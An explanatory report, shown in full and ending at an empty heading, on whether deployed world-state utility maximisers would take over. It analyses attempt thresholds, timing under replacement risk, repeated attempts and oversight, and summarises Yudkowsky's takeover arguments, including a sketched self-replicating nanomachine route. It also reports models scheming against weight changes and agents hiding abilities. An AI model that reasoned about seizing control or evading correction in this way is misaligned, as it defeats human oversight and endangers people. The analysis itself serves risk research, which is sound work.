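# Would AI agents that maximise utility over world states win once deployed?

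## What a world-state utility maximiser is, and what winning would mean

A world-state utility maximiser is an agent that ranks its possible actions only by how good it expects the resulting world to be. Lying, stealing and keeping a promise matter to it only through their consequences. People who worry about advanced AI have long treated this kind of agent as the central case of a dangerous machine, because a very capable one whose goals differed from humanity's would seem to have strong reasons to take control of the world and no scruples about doing so.

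People disagree about whether it would succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the subject, expects the newest AI systems to be far more capable than humanity, and society to have little effective control over the companies that build and deploy them. If both assumptions hold, it would obviously succeed. If either fails, the outcome is much less clear and depends a lot on how well the world can withstand an attack and how closely society watches AI companies and their systems.

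### Utility functions and what they range over

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent likes better. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces the idea with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value in money is £3, since half of 10 minus half of 4 is 3. Expected utility uses the same sum, with utilities in place of pounds and the agent's own degrees of belief in place of known chances:

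EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(s, a), summed over every possible state s.

Here Cr(s) is how strongly the agent believes that the world is in state s, and U(s, a) is the utility of what happens if it does a in that state. A maximiser picks the act with the highest total. Only the relative sizes of the utilities matter, because under the definition in LessWrong's *Decision theory*, multiplying them all by a positive constant or adding the same amount to each leaves every decision the same.

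An agent need not do this arithmetic to count as a maximiser. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, then some utility function exists whose expected value the agent always acts as if it were maximising. The usual modern version has four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
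- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when that chance is low enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, then it prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.

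The theorem doesn't specify what an outcome is. An outcome can be a state of the world, including who is alive and who owns what, or a whole history, meaning the sequence of states the agent passed through and everything it did along the way. An agent with a utility function over histories can care whether it lied, or whether it was the first to cheat in a long series of dealings, and still be an expected utility maximiser in the technical sense.

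For example, suppose that trading agent A wants only profit. Today it can make a legal trade worth £5,000, make a trade on inside information worth £9,000 after subtracting the expected fine, or do nothing. A makes the inside trade, because it cares about the law only insofar as breaking it reduces profit. Now suppose that agent B gets a utility of 1 for copying A whenever A would act legally, and for making no trade whenever A would break the law. It gets 0 for anything else. B earns the same as A on any day when A's best option is legal, but today it makes no trade and earns nothing.

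B maximises expected utility as strictly as A does. Its refusal to break the law costs it money, and this particular rule costs more than necessary because B passes up the legal £5,000 as well as the illegal £9,000. A better design would look for the most profitable legal trade. But B's loss comes from obeying the law, and its preferences contain no inconsistency that a rival could exploit.

An agent's goals can also cover less than the whole world. A chess program considers only legal moves. It will not hack its opponent's computer or insult a human player to unsettle them, although either might improve its chances. It still plays far better than any human.

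### The argument from exploitation

Given these alternatives, anyone who expects AI systems to be world-state maximisers needs a reason. The best-known one starts from trades that an inconsistent agent would accept. For example, an agent with an apple might pay a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. It would end up with the same apple and three pence less. Philosophers call such a sequence of trades a money pump.

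The argument starts with the claim that anyone who violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions is open to a money pump. Developers facing market competition, and eventually AI systems themselves, will put enormous effort into making AI competent, and competent agents do not let others exploit them this way. The conclusion is that advanced AI will satisfy the conditions and behave as an expected utility maximiser. Many people also assume, often without marking it as a further step, that such an agent will have no side constraints, care about the whole future, and want as many resources as it can get. Bales traces the core of the argument to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who sketched it in 2008, and to Yudkowsky, who developed it, but notes that Yudkowsky's own views are subtler.

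Bales rejects every premise. Nobody has found a money pump for violations of continuity. The closest case is an agent so averse to some outcome that it will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of it, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller risk. The agent never suffers a guaranteed loss, although its behaviour looks odd.

Competent agents also don't have to be immune to exploitation. A three-member company board that votes by majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even when each member's preferences are consistent, and companies with such boards survive in highly competitive markets. An exploitable preference does harm only if someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the means. People who take advantage of others mostly rely on lies, threats or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against those. Consistency also takes computation, and exact maximisation over a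 finely detailed picture of the world is computationally intractable. Bales concludes only that pressure for competence will probably push AI systems towards approximating expected utility maximisers, above all in situations they are likely to meet.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that none of the theorems usually cited shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or be liable to follow a strategy that another available strategy beats. The condition he and others doubt most is completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences might be unable to rank a painting against either £10 or £11. It could then swap £11 for the painting and the painting for £10, losing a pound for nothing. But it can avoid this by remembering what it has turned down and refusing anything worse. That rule depends on the agent's past choices, so it already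 goes beyond preferences over the present state of the world.

A commenter on Thornley's post thought completeness perfectly reasonable and challenged him to describe a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system that lacked it. Bales, too, suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness works if the aim is only to predict how an AI system will behave. The dispute is unresolved, but it matters little here because a different objection succeeds even if we grant all four conditions.

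Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised that objection in 2018. A robot that only twitches is maximising a utility function that gives a high value to twitching. Bales makes the general point that, for any behaviour, one can write down a utility function that gives positive value to exactly those acts and zero to everything else. Even the fruit trader is consistent if it values a banana at noon above an apple at noon, a carrot at one o'clock above a banana at one o'clock, and an apple at two above a carrot at two. So predicting only that an AI system will maximise expected utility rules out no behaviour. Concluding that the system will be a world-state maximiser requires a further premise about what it will want, which money pumps do not supply.

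Bales thinks utility theory can still be useful. One could argue that AI systems will have fairly simple utility functions, because these are easier to compute with, or one could study current training methods for clues about what the functions will be. Either approach might narrow the possibilities enough to support real predictions. But those predictions would depend mostly on the claim about goals, which needs its own evidence.

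### Whether anyone would build one

Defenders of the worry can drop the theorem and make an empirical claim instead. Agents that care about the whole world and have no preferences over actions might be easier to train, might do better in competition, and might be what emerges once AI systems carry out AI research.

The point about training has some merit, because feedback on results is easier and faster to get than feedback on whether rules were followed. A trading firm knows its profit every evening, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The problem is worse with very capable agents, since overseers may be unable to tell whether an agent is obeying a rule such as "do not deceive us", and training against the visible signs of deception may only teach it to hide them.

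The extra cost of training an agent to follow rules has a rough ceiling. A developer could train an unconstrained agent, then train another to imitate it except where it would break a rule. Very roughly, that means two training runs instead of one, which is a lot of money but the same order of magnitude. But the developer has to build the unconstrained agent first. That may be acceptable if the agent is around human level, but the method doesn't help if the agent is capable enough to take control before anyone has copied it.

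A method called MONA avoids training that unconstrained agent. It rewards each action using only the current step's reward and an overseer's judgement of the action, so the agent gains nothing from a multi-step scheme to corrupt its reward. Simple versions work to some extent. Nobody yet knows how to confirm that a much more capable agent trained this way would really care about the constraint, since good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a system that can recognise when it is being tested.

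Commercial incentives mostly favour constrained agents, at least for now. A single-minded maximiser with access to a company's accounts or servers can do a lot of damage without being superintelligent. Even one with the right values might miscalculate, and employers give rules to people they trust for the same reason. These incentives weaken if companies come to think they are in a race for superintelligence, or as people give AI systems broader authority. Automated research adds further uncertainty, because AI systems that design their successors might discard trained constraints as clumsy additions to the real goal, or might find a new kind of AI whose values are harder to shape. Constraints might also survive. People resent some of the rules they live under and regard others, such as being kind to a partner, as part of who they are, and it is unclear which of these a trained constraint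 would resemble.

*General agents need world models*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, proves that any agent able to achieve a large enough set of simple goals, within a bounded error, must have learned a model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's behaviour. The proof does not establish what such an agent wants.

The evidence about what AI systems want is mixed. Language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights, the numerical parameters that determine how they behave, much as a maximiser in a story would. The essay *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* raises the question of whether all minds converge on this behaviour as they become smarter, or whether the models are imitating what people have written about AI. If they are imitating, different training text might change the behaviour.

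*AI Vs. Human Value Drift*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes current models much more favourably, as more law-abiding and more sociable than most humans, and places the danger in how their values might drift later. To support this view, it invites readers to ask their favourite model, but a model's answers are poor evidence of what it would do with real power. On the whole, present language models do not look like pure world-state maximisers, though they sometimes act like them. Some people will probably build a true maximiser on purpose, since people already deploy AI systems with instructions to be evil.

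### Why such an agent would want power

A goal can sound harmless and still give an agent reasons to seek control. Instrumental convergence, stated early on by Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as power and survival. Bales illustrates this with a utility function that gives one unit for each game of chess won, with no limit on where, when or how many. The agent wins no games after someone switches it off, and wins more games with more computers. So it has a reason to stay running and to acquire hardware, although neither is part of its utility function.

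The chess program described earlier has no such reason, mainly because it considers only moves on the board. But a small goal offers less protection than it seems to if the agent can act anywhere in the world. An agent whose only goal is to keep a particular house safe can always make it a little safer by gaining more power, first over the locks, then over the street, then over the government that might one day build a road there. Each step adds less safety than the one before, but the gain may never fall quite to zero.

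Preferences about actions, or a narrow enough range of available actions, would stop this escalation. A world-state maximiser has no preferences about actions, by definition. But it could have a reason to want power and still decide not to grab it, because an attempt can fail, and the agent would then lose whatever it would have gained by continuing to cooperate.

### Deployment, and what the outcome turns on

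Deployment means putting a system to work with real tools and access. It can be external, when customers use the system, or internal, when the developer uses it. Internal deployment may come first and matter more. An agent that helps build the next model works close to the training process, the stored weights and the security measures meant to contain it, and it may do so before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

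After such agents are deployed, the outcome depends heavily on the capability gap, meaning how far they exceed what humanity can do with all its other tools, including other AI systems. This gap could be modest even if the agents outperformed every human expert, provided that defenders had AI systems nearly as good and could trust them.

It also depends on defensive stability, which is how well the world can stop, absorb and recover from attacks by capable agents without losing control. A hospital network that can run on paper records for a month is more stable than one that cannot. Because stability includes recovery, an attack that gets through does not by itself show that a society lacked it.

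Oversight of developers and deployers is society's ability to see what AI companies and their customers are doing, judge it, and make them change or stop. It can work earlier than the other two, by keeping tools and access from a dangerous agent or by making safety research worth a company's money. Very good oversight might come close to being sufficient. Oversight can also shrink the capability gap, if regulators slow the strongest systems while defenders catch up, and improve defences, if companies have to report the attacks their agents attempt.

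### What counts as winning

In the rest of this report, winning means gaining control that humanity cannot reverse. Both a sudden seizure and gradual displacement would count. In gradual displacement, no single day looks like a defeat, but people hand over one function after another until they no longer have the means to take any of them back.

Human extinction is the most extreme way the agents could win, though public debate tends to treat it as the only one. Humans might instead survive but permanently lose control, with no vote, strike or off-switch that could change what the agents do. Their lives could then be wretched or quite pleasant, depending on the agents' goals. Or the agents might hold most of the world's resources and leave people a small share, perhaps with some freedom to run their own affairs within it. Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, who have both written on AI risk for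 many years, think it quite likely that AI systems would keep humans alive, and object to confident statements that everyone would die. Even if they are right, humanity could lose its say over nearly everything beyond its own share, including the reachable parts of space.

*Varieties of doom* complains that people slide between outcomes of this kind, some less bad than death and some worse, and so seem to agree more than they do. Distinguishing extinction from loss of control affects how one reads evidence. If some human communities could survive any engineered pandemic, that would be a reason to doubt extinction, but it would show very little about whether the survivors could regain control. An agent that can win without killing everyone also has an easier task than one that has to kill everyone to win. An attempt that kills millions of people and then fails is a catastrophe but not a win.

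Suppose developers have built world-state utility maximisers, by mistake or by choice, and deployed them with real tools and access. Suppose also that these agents rank possible worlds differently from the way humanity does.

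## When such an agent would try to take control, and what sets its odds

An agent that would like to run the world still has to decide whether an attempt is worth the risk. Let W be the utility, by the agent's own lights, of the world after a successful attempt, F the utility of the world after a failed one, and C the utility it expects if it never tries and goes on cooperating. If the agent puts its chance of success at p, an attempt has an expected utility of

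p × W + (1 − p) × F.

The agent tries when this is greater than C. Assuming that it likes success better than failure, we can rearrange this to

p > (C − F) / (W − F).

The right-hand side is the attempt threshold, the lowest probability of success at which trying is worth more to the agent than continuing to cooperate.

Stretching or shifting a utility scale changes no decision, so we can set W to 1 and F to 0, which makes the threshold equal to C. If cooperating gives the agent a tenth of what control would, then C = 0.1 and the agent tries whenever its chance of success is above 10%. If C = 0.9, the chance must be above 90%. If C is one millionth, a chance slightly above one in a million is enough.

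When C is no higher than F, the agent will try to take control however small its chance of success. This could happen if its developer is going to delete it whatever it does. If failure is worse, the agent needs a better chance of success before it will try. With W at 1 and C at 0.1, lowering F from 0 to −1 raises the threshold from 10% to 55%. But a world-state maximiser doesn't care about punishment itself. The prospect of failure deters it only if the world afterwards would be worse by its own standards, for example because its developer would train a successor with opposed goals.

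### How much the agent wants more

C depends on what the agent gets by cooperating and on how much it would value having more. *Defect or Cooperate*, an online post, considers an AI called Clippy, one of ten AI systems that could share 10^30 kilograms of usable matter. Clippy's utility is linear in resources, meaning that twice as much matter is twice as good. If all ten cooperate, it gets a tenth. *Defect or Cooperate* calculates that Clippy cooperates only if it is at least ten times as likely to receive its share as to succeed in seizing everything. If Clippy is certain to receive its share by cooperating, it will try to seize everything once its chance of success exceeds 10%. If there is a 50% chance that one of the other nine seizes everything first, that threshold falls to 5%. C is therefore uncertain too, and an agent that doubts the arrangement will hold has less reason to cooperate.

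An agent whose utility is linear in resources has a low threshold because the reachable universe is so much larger than anything humans are likely to offer. Diminishing returns raise the threshold. An agent that values its first tonne of matter far more than its billionth gets much of what it wants from a small share, and it would risk that share by trying to take control. The table gives the threshold for three kinds of agent, assuming failure leaves the agent with one kilogram and success gives it all 10^30 kilograms.

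| Share of resources from cooperating | Utility proportional to resources | Utility proportional to their square root | Utility proportional to their logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 97% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| One millionth | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 80% |

The chance of success an agent would need before acting depends heavily on the shape of its utility function. In the bottom row, the offer and the prize are the same, but one agent would act on a one-in-a-million chance and another would need better than four in five. Nobody knows what shape a misaligned agent's utility function would have. If its utility is a count of something, such as chess games won, the linear column applies. If a modest amount of resources would fully satisfy its goal, its threshold is close to 100%.

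### When waiting pays

The threshold compares trying with never trying, but an agent can also try later. Suppose its chance of success is 5% now and will be 20% next year, because by then people will have given it more access. If there is a 50% risk that its developer replaces it first, waiting gives it a 10% chance of success, so it waits. If the risk is 90%, waiting gives it only a 2% chance, so it acts now. At a risk of 75%, it is indifferent, because both options give it a 5% chance.

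The prospect of replacement can therefore provoke earlier and weaker attempts, which isn't always bad for humanity. If the agent was going to try at some point anyway, people are safer if it hurries and has a 5% chance of taking control than if it waits and has a 10% chance. In this example the agent's expected utility equals its chance of taking control, so anything that lowers its expected utility makes people safer.

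The threat of replacement can also cause an attempt by an agent that would otherwise have gone on cooperating. Suppose secure cooperation is worth 0.3 to the agent. Neither a 5% chance of success now nor a 20% chance next year is good enough, so it never tries. Now suppose it learns that it faces a 90% risk of replacement, and that a world run without it would be worth nothing to it. Cooperation is then worth only 0.03, so the agent prefers the 5% chance and tries now.

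The example leaves out a lot. It treats replacement as a total loss, but a successor with similar goals might serve the agent's purposes nearly as well, so the agent could wait. It ignores the agent's gains from a year of cooperation. It also assumes that the odds improve with time, though defenders may be improving faster than the agent. The agent may have less risky options than a takeover, such as hiding its abilities or making itself hard to do without. Finally, the agent acts on its own estimate of its chances, which may be wrong. If it is willing to try at a 10% chance of success and believes its chance is 15%, it will try even if the true chance is 1%.

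A formal model can give a much gloomier answer if it leaves out any reason to wait and any chance of failure. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that earns the same reward at every time step while it runs. At each step there is a fixed probability that humans shut it down for good. The agent can accept a one-time loss of reward to remove that risk forever, and the attempt always works. Since nothing in the model changes over time, the agent should act either at once or never.

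If an agent faces a 1% risk of shutdown at each step and values each step's reward at 99% of the one before, cooperating is worth about 50 steps of reward and taking control about 99. So the agent would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to be safe from shutdown. Saklakov concludes that a far-sighted misaligned agent has a strong incentive to confront humans even when the shutdown risk is modest.

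This result depends heavily on the assumption that the takeover is certain to succeed. If a failed attempt instead ends in shutdown with no further reward, the same agent needs about a 51% chance of success before it would try, even if the attempt itself doesn't reduce its reward. However, the agent in this model gets the same reward per step before and after the takeover, so it gains security but no extra resources. An agent that could use the rest of the world's resources would accept lower odds.

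### What changes when takeover is hard

These calculations assume that the agent considers a takeover. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the conditions for this. The agent must be able to search for plans, choose among them by some criteria, and stick to its choice long enough to carry it out. Its behaviour in the case at hand must come from this planning, and at least one of the plans it considers must involve seizing power. It must also care about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into more computers, however much they would help.

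Carlsmith expects future agents to meet most of these conditions by default, because companies want AI systems that can run long projects without help. He is less sure how far ahead they will look. He sees no strong commercial case for an agent that cares about the unlimited future, although a job such as helping a company grow over five years needs some patience. This uncertainty applies even to a world-state maximiser, because the outcomes it cares about could all lie within the next week.

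He then asks whether taking power would be rational for the agent overall, using terms that correspond closely to the symbols above. "Satisfaction" is how good the agent's best peaceful option is (C). "Ambition" is how much the agent values the power it would end up with, which is most of W. "Failure aversion" is how much it dislikes the worlds where it tries and fails, which determines F. Carlsmith's earlier post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, lists the chance of success as a separate factor. Both accounts also include "inhibition", which is how much the agent dislikes what it would have to do to take power, such as lying or killing.

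Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and she would then have to live abroad under a false name. To put numbers on his example, suppose that failure is worth 0 to her, life on the run with the money 1, and her present job 0.6. She would need more than a 60% chance of success to make the theft worthwhile, so she stays honest at 50% even if she has no moral objection to theft. A world-state maximiser is like an employee with no such objection. It can be held back only by the value it places on its current situation, its odds of success and how bad failure would be for it.

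W also has to be the value of the world the agent could actually get. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith describes someone who would gladly accept a peaceful kingdom but could seize it only by destroying it. An agent that needs power grids and chip factories to survive has a similar problem, because a fight that destroyed them would lower W and raise the threshold. So would having to share what it gained with other AI systems that have different goals.

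The classic argument for AI takeover, which Carlsmith finds in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and in much of Yudkowsky's writing, avoids most of these complications by assuming that takeover is very easy. The agent has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all opposition, and it has many ways to use it. Failure is then so unlikely that F hardly matters. If the agent has inhibitions, it can usually find a way to take over that doesn't trigger them. Even a slight preference for control is therefore enough to make it try. With a 99.9% chance of success, it tries unless cooperating gives it at least 99.9% of what it could get by winning.

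Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. This makes sense if attempting a takeover has almost no downside. But if the attempt had a 50% chance of success, and people would melt down the paperclip if it failed, the agent would be risking a paperclip it is almost sure it has already made for a tiny gain in confidence. Its threshold for trying is close to 100%, so it would not try at these odds.

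Carlsmith finds the classic case, in which a superintelligent agent ends up with this kind of power, worryingly plausible, especially if AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it within months. But he thinks humanity may well be able to avoid it. He is less hopeful about avoiding a broader condition he calls global vulnerability, in which people stay in control only because AI systems choose not to seek power or because active efforts keep stopping them. Under that condition, the agents' odds and alternatives matter a great deal.

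Societies discourage crime both by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. Carlsmith wants AI developers to use a similar mixture, and criticises discussions of AI safety for concentrating on the extremes, either an AI that people could trust with any amount of power or defences that would hold whatever the AI wanted. Moral teaching has already failed with a world-state maximiser, but people can still make a takeover less likely to succeed, the peaceful alternative better, or control less useful to the agent. He argues that even if some later system could take over easily, the incentives of earlier and weaker agents matter, because those agents could do much of the safety and security work needed to prepare for that system.

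Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, such as a drive to improve themselves, unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that these drives are less threatening when an AI could plausibly defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. Worse odds make an attempt less likely to work and also give the agent less reason to make one.

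A toy calculation shows how strong this double effect can be. Suppose that W = 1 and F = 0, and that we know so little about an agent's goals that its C could be anything between 0 and 1 with equal probability. An agent with a 40% chance of success then tries with probability 40%, so its overall chance of taking control is 16%. If its chance of success falls to 20%, the overall chance falls to 4%. Halving the odds of success therefore cuts the overall chance to a quarter, and if agents get stronger, doubling the odds from 20% to 40% quadruples it. This result depends on C being spread out. If most agents have utility linear in resources and take the whole reachable universe into account, nearly all of them will have values of C close to zero. They will then try at almost any odds, so halving those odds only halves the overall chance.

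Shulman also suggested that if nobody can build reliably safe AI, developers could aim for systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and people could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets from cooperating and what it would get from successful aggression. Both proposals raise C relative to W. The first requires someone to shape the agent's goals, which a developer who has built a world-state maximiser by accident has already failed to do. The second requires someone to make the agent a promise that it believes.

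### Whether most goals favour seeking power

The calculations so far use an assumed value for C. They don't show how often real agents would prefer control to the peaceful alternative. Several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to answer that question by proving that agents with most possible goals would seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these results don't strongly support fears of catastrophe. He has also pointed out that more power would help almost anyone, including toddlers, get what they want, but that it doesn't follow that toddlers are disposed to disempower humanity.

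In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) accepts much of the criticism and agrees that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof. The existing theorems assume, for example, that the agent maximises a sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less, or that it lives in a world divided into regions with fixed rules for how resources grow. Tarsney tries to defend what is right in the idea with fewer assumptions.

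Tarsney's agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. It maximises expected utility, but its utility function is random. Every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, no set of preferences is ruled out in advance, and it always prefers some outcomes to others. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes it could bring about. If one option keeps open everything another does and more, the random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might roughly do, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

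Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, had warned that such results can be trivial, because some definitions of power make it useful by definition. Tarsney replies that his proofs are elementary but still informative. An agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. With some idealisation, survival, information and resources also count as forms of power in his sense.

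But real choices nearly always close some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what a random agent will do. For example, suppose an agent faces three possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving a 50% chance of each of the others. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. An agent that is happy with everything except a single disaster prefers the first option, because ruling out the disaster makes a satisfactory outcome certain instead of 80% likely. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 60% chance instead of 50%. Whichever option is said to confer more power, the ranking fails to predict one of these choices.

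This difficulty mostly disappears when an agent could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better than that, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. So Tarsney concludes that the claim about power-seeking predicts most where agents have a good chance of near-total control, and may predict rather little in a world of many powerful actors, where pursuing power has great risks and drawbacks. Carlsmith reached much the same conclusion by a different argument.

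Even then, the result shows that W is higher than C for most agents, but not how much higher, and the threshold depends on that difference. Tarsney says the most interesting calculation would be how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it worse off. He leaves this to others because it needs good assumptions about the agent's goals.

A simple version shows how much the answer depends on F, the value of failure. Set W at 1 and the chance of success at 1%. If F is 0 and C is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent tries 1% of the time. If F is also equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the agent tries 50.5% of the time, because about half of all such agents would prefer the world after a failed attempt to the one they have. The second assumption is hard to believe for an agent that expects its developer to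 delete it if it fails, but some assumption about F is unavoidable.

Wanting power is also different from wanting to take it from people. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, which is the situation here because the agents rank possible worlds differently from humanity.

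### How repeated attempts add up

One agent with poor odds may not be very alarming. But companies deploy many agents and keep replacing them with new ones, and humanity has to survive every attempt. If there are n attempts, each with the same chance p of success, and none affects the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If fifty independent attempts each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39%. Cutting the chance per attempt to 0.1% lowers that to about 5%, and so does cutting the number of attempts to five. At these low odds, the two tenfold cuts help about equally.

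The capability gap and defensive stability mostly determine p. A larger gap raises it, and greater stability lowers it. Oversight of developers and deployers mainly lowers n, by keeping dangerous agents out of deployment, limiting what they can access, and withdrawing a model after the first signs of trouble. Oversight can also lower p, for example when a monitor interrupts an attempt halfway, and better defences also lower n because fewer agents will think an attempt worth making.

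These numbers are only illustrations, and an agent that would attempt a takeover with a 0.1% or 1% chance of success is already unusual. If cooperating gave it even a tenth of what it wants, it would refuse such odds unless it misjudged them or expected its developer to replace it soon. Fifty such attempts would need fifty agents with very little to lose or very poor judgement. The formula also suits sudden seizures of control better than gradual displacement. An agent that asks for slightly wider access and is refused has lost almost nothing, so F is close to C and even a modest chance of success makes the request worthwhile. A long series of such requests could add up to a loss of control even if none of them looks like an attempt to take it.

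Treating the attempts as independent is also a strong assumption, because defenders learn from failures. If the chance of success starts at 1% and defenders learn enough from each failure to halve it, the total chance never exceeds about 2%, no matter how many attempts follow. This requires people to notice the failures and fix the weaknesses they reveal. If they don't notice a failure, the agent can still learn from it.

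Attempts may also succeed or fail together because they depend on the same weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world's defences have a flaw giving every attempt a 10% chance of success, and a 90% chance that they have no flaw and every attempt fails. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is now about 10%, instead of the 39% it would be if the attempts were independent. But most of that risk comes from the early attempts, and after fifty failures people could be fairly confident that this flaw didn't exist.

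They could not be confident about the next generation of agents, because p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, changes as the agents improve. If p starts at 0.1% and doubles with each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 72%. The first five attempts contribute only about 3 percentage points of that, so a run of early failures would be very weak evidence that later attempts would fail.

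## The view that a far more capable agent wins

If an agent has a 99% chance of succeeding at each attempt, cutting the number of attempts from fifty to five barely lowers its overall chance of success, because one would almost certainly be enough. Oversight would have to prevent every attempt. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that humanity would be in roughly this position against a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The book's sixth chapter is titled "We'd Lose" and has an online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*.

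Yudkowsky had argued this before, in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website, and in a series of conversations with other researchers in late 2021, which MIRI also published. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as people can. Much of this work is about why developers would fail to give such an AI acceptable goals. We have already supposed that they failed, which leaves five claims about what happens next:

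- AI passes the human range of ability quickly.
- A much better planner finds ways to win that its opponents can't foresee.
- It hides its aims until it can succeed.
- Humanity gets no second try after the first real failure.
- The people who could stop it are too slow and too divided.

Yudkowsky expects the result to be that everyone dies, though the agents could win without that.

### Passing the human range

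AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, surpassed everything people had learned about the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Yudkowsky concludes that AI won't be limited to human ability or to the speed at which people learn. In theory, learning can take far less evidence than people usually need. The answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty answers could pick out one hypothesis from about a million.

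But AlphaZero's day was the training time of one finished program, after decades of research on computer games, so it doesn't tell us how long a whole field takes to go from human level to far beyond it. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that chess programs reached the level of a human amateur in the 1950s but didn't reach the world champion's level until 1997.

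Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought there might be a long period in which AI was clever enough to help with safety research but not yet dangerous. In the first of his conversations with Ngo, in September 2021, Yudkowsky roughly estimated that AI would spend less than five years near human level before someone could destroy the world by running it with more computing power. He said he was less sure of this than of some of his other claims.

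Yudkowsky had written a lot about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and uses the added ability to improve it again. In a later conversation with Ngo, he admitted he had missed the more boring possibility that developers could get powerful AI simply by using far more computing power. He still thought that a sufficiently smart AI would improve itself very rapidly once people lost control of it. Christiano, who took part in the same series of conversations, expected AI's impact to grow gradually and predictably over decades.

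### Plans that people can't foresee

Someone in the thirteenth century who saw the full design of an air conditioner still wouldn't understand why cold air came out, because it relies on physical laws that nobody knew then. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could beat people in the same way, perhaps by exploiting features of the human mind that nobody understands. So he doesn't accept people's inability to say how it would win as evidence that it couldn't.

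He does describe one route, as a minimum for what such an AI could do. The AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone who has no idea they are working for an AI to mix the results. The mixture builds microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. A page on the book's website, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, lists more ordinary options. An AI could hack robots or trick the people who run them, companies might put it in charge of robots, or it might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology lab.

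Yudkowsky recalls critics objecting that even a superintelligence couldn't work out how proteins fold without a planet-sized computer. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 then made enormous progress on predicting protein shapes using ordinary computers. That is a good reason not to assume a scientific problem will stay unsolved, but it is much weaker evidence for the killer machines, since predicting the shape of a natural protein is a long way from designing a new device that copies itself outdoors.

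The air conditioner argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a takeover is impossible because they can't imagine one, but it doesn't show that a winning plan exists. We can predict, without knowing any of the moves, that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner, because grandmasters have beaten so many beginners from equal positions. A beginner with enough extra pieces would win, and the number needed depends on how much better the grandmaster is. Humanity would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and computers, and nobody has observed a contest like that. The claim about unforeseeable plans therefore assumes that no defence people are likely to build could make up for so large a capability gap.

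Yudkowsky accepts that even a superintelligence might not beat a person at a game as simple as noughts and crosses. Grace calls this a lack of headroom, and gives the example of weather forecasting, where chaos probably prevents AI from forecasting much further ahead than people can. But she guesses that there is plenty of headroom overall. An agent can also win a contest without being close to perfect, as long as it is better than its opponent.

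### Waiting until it can win

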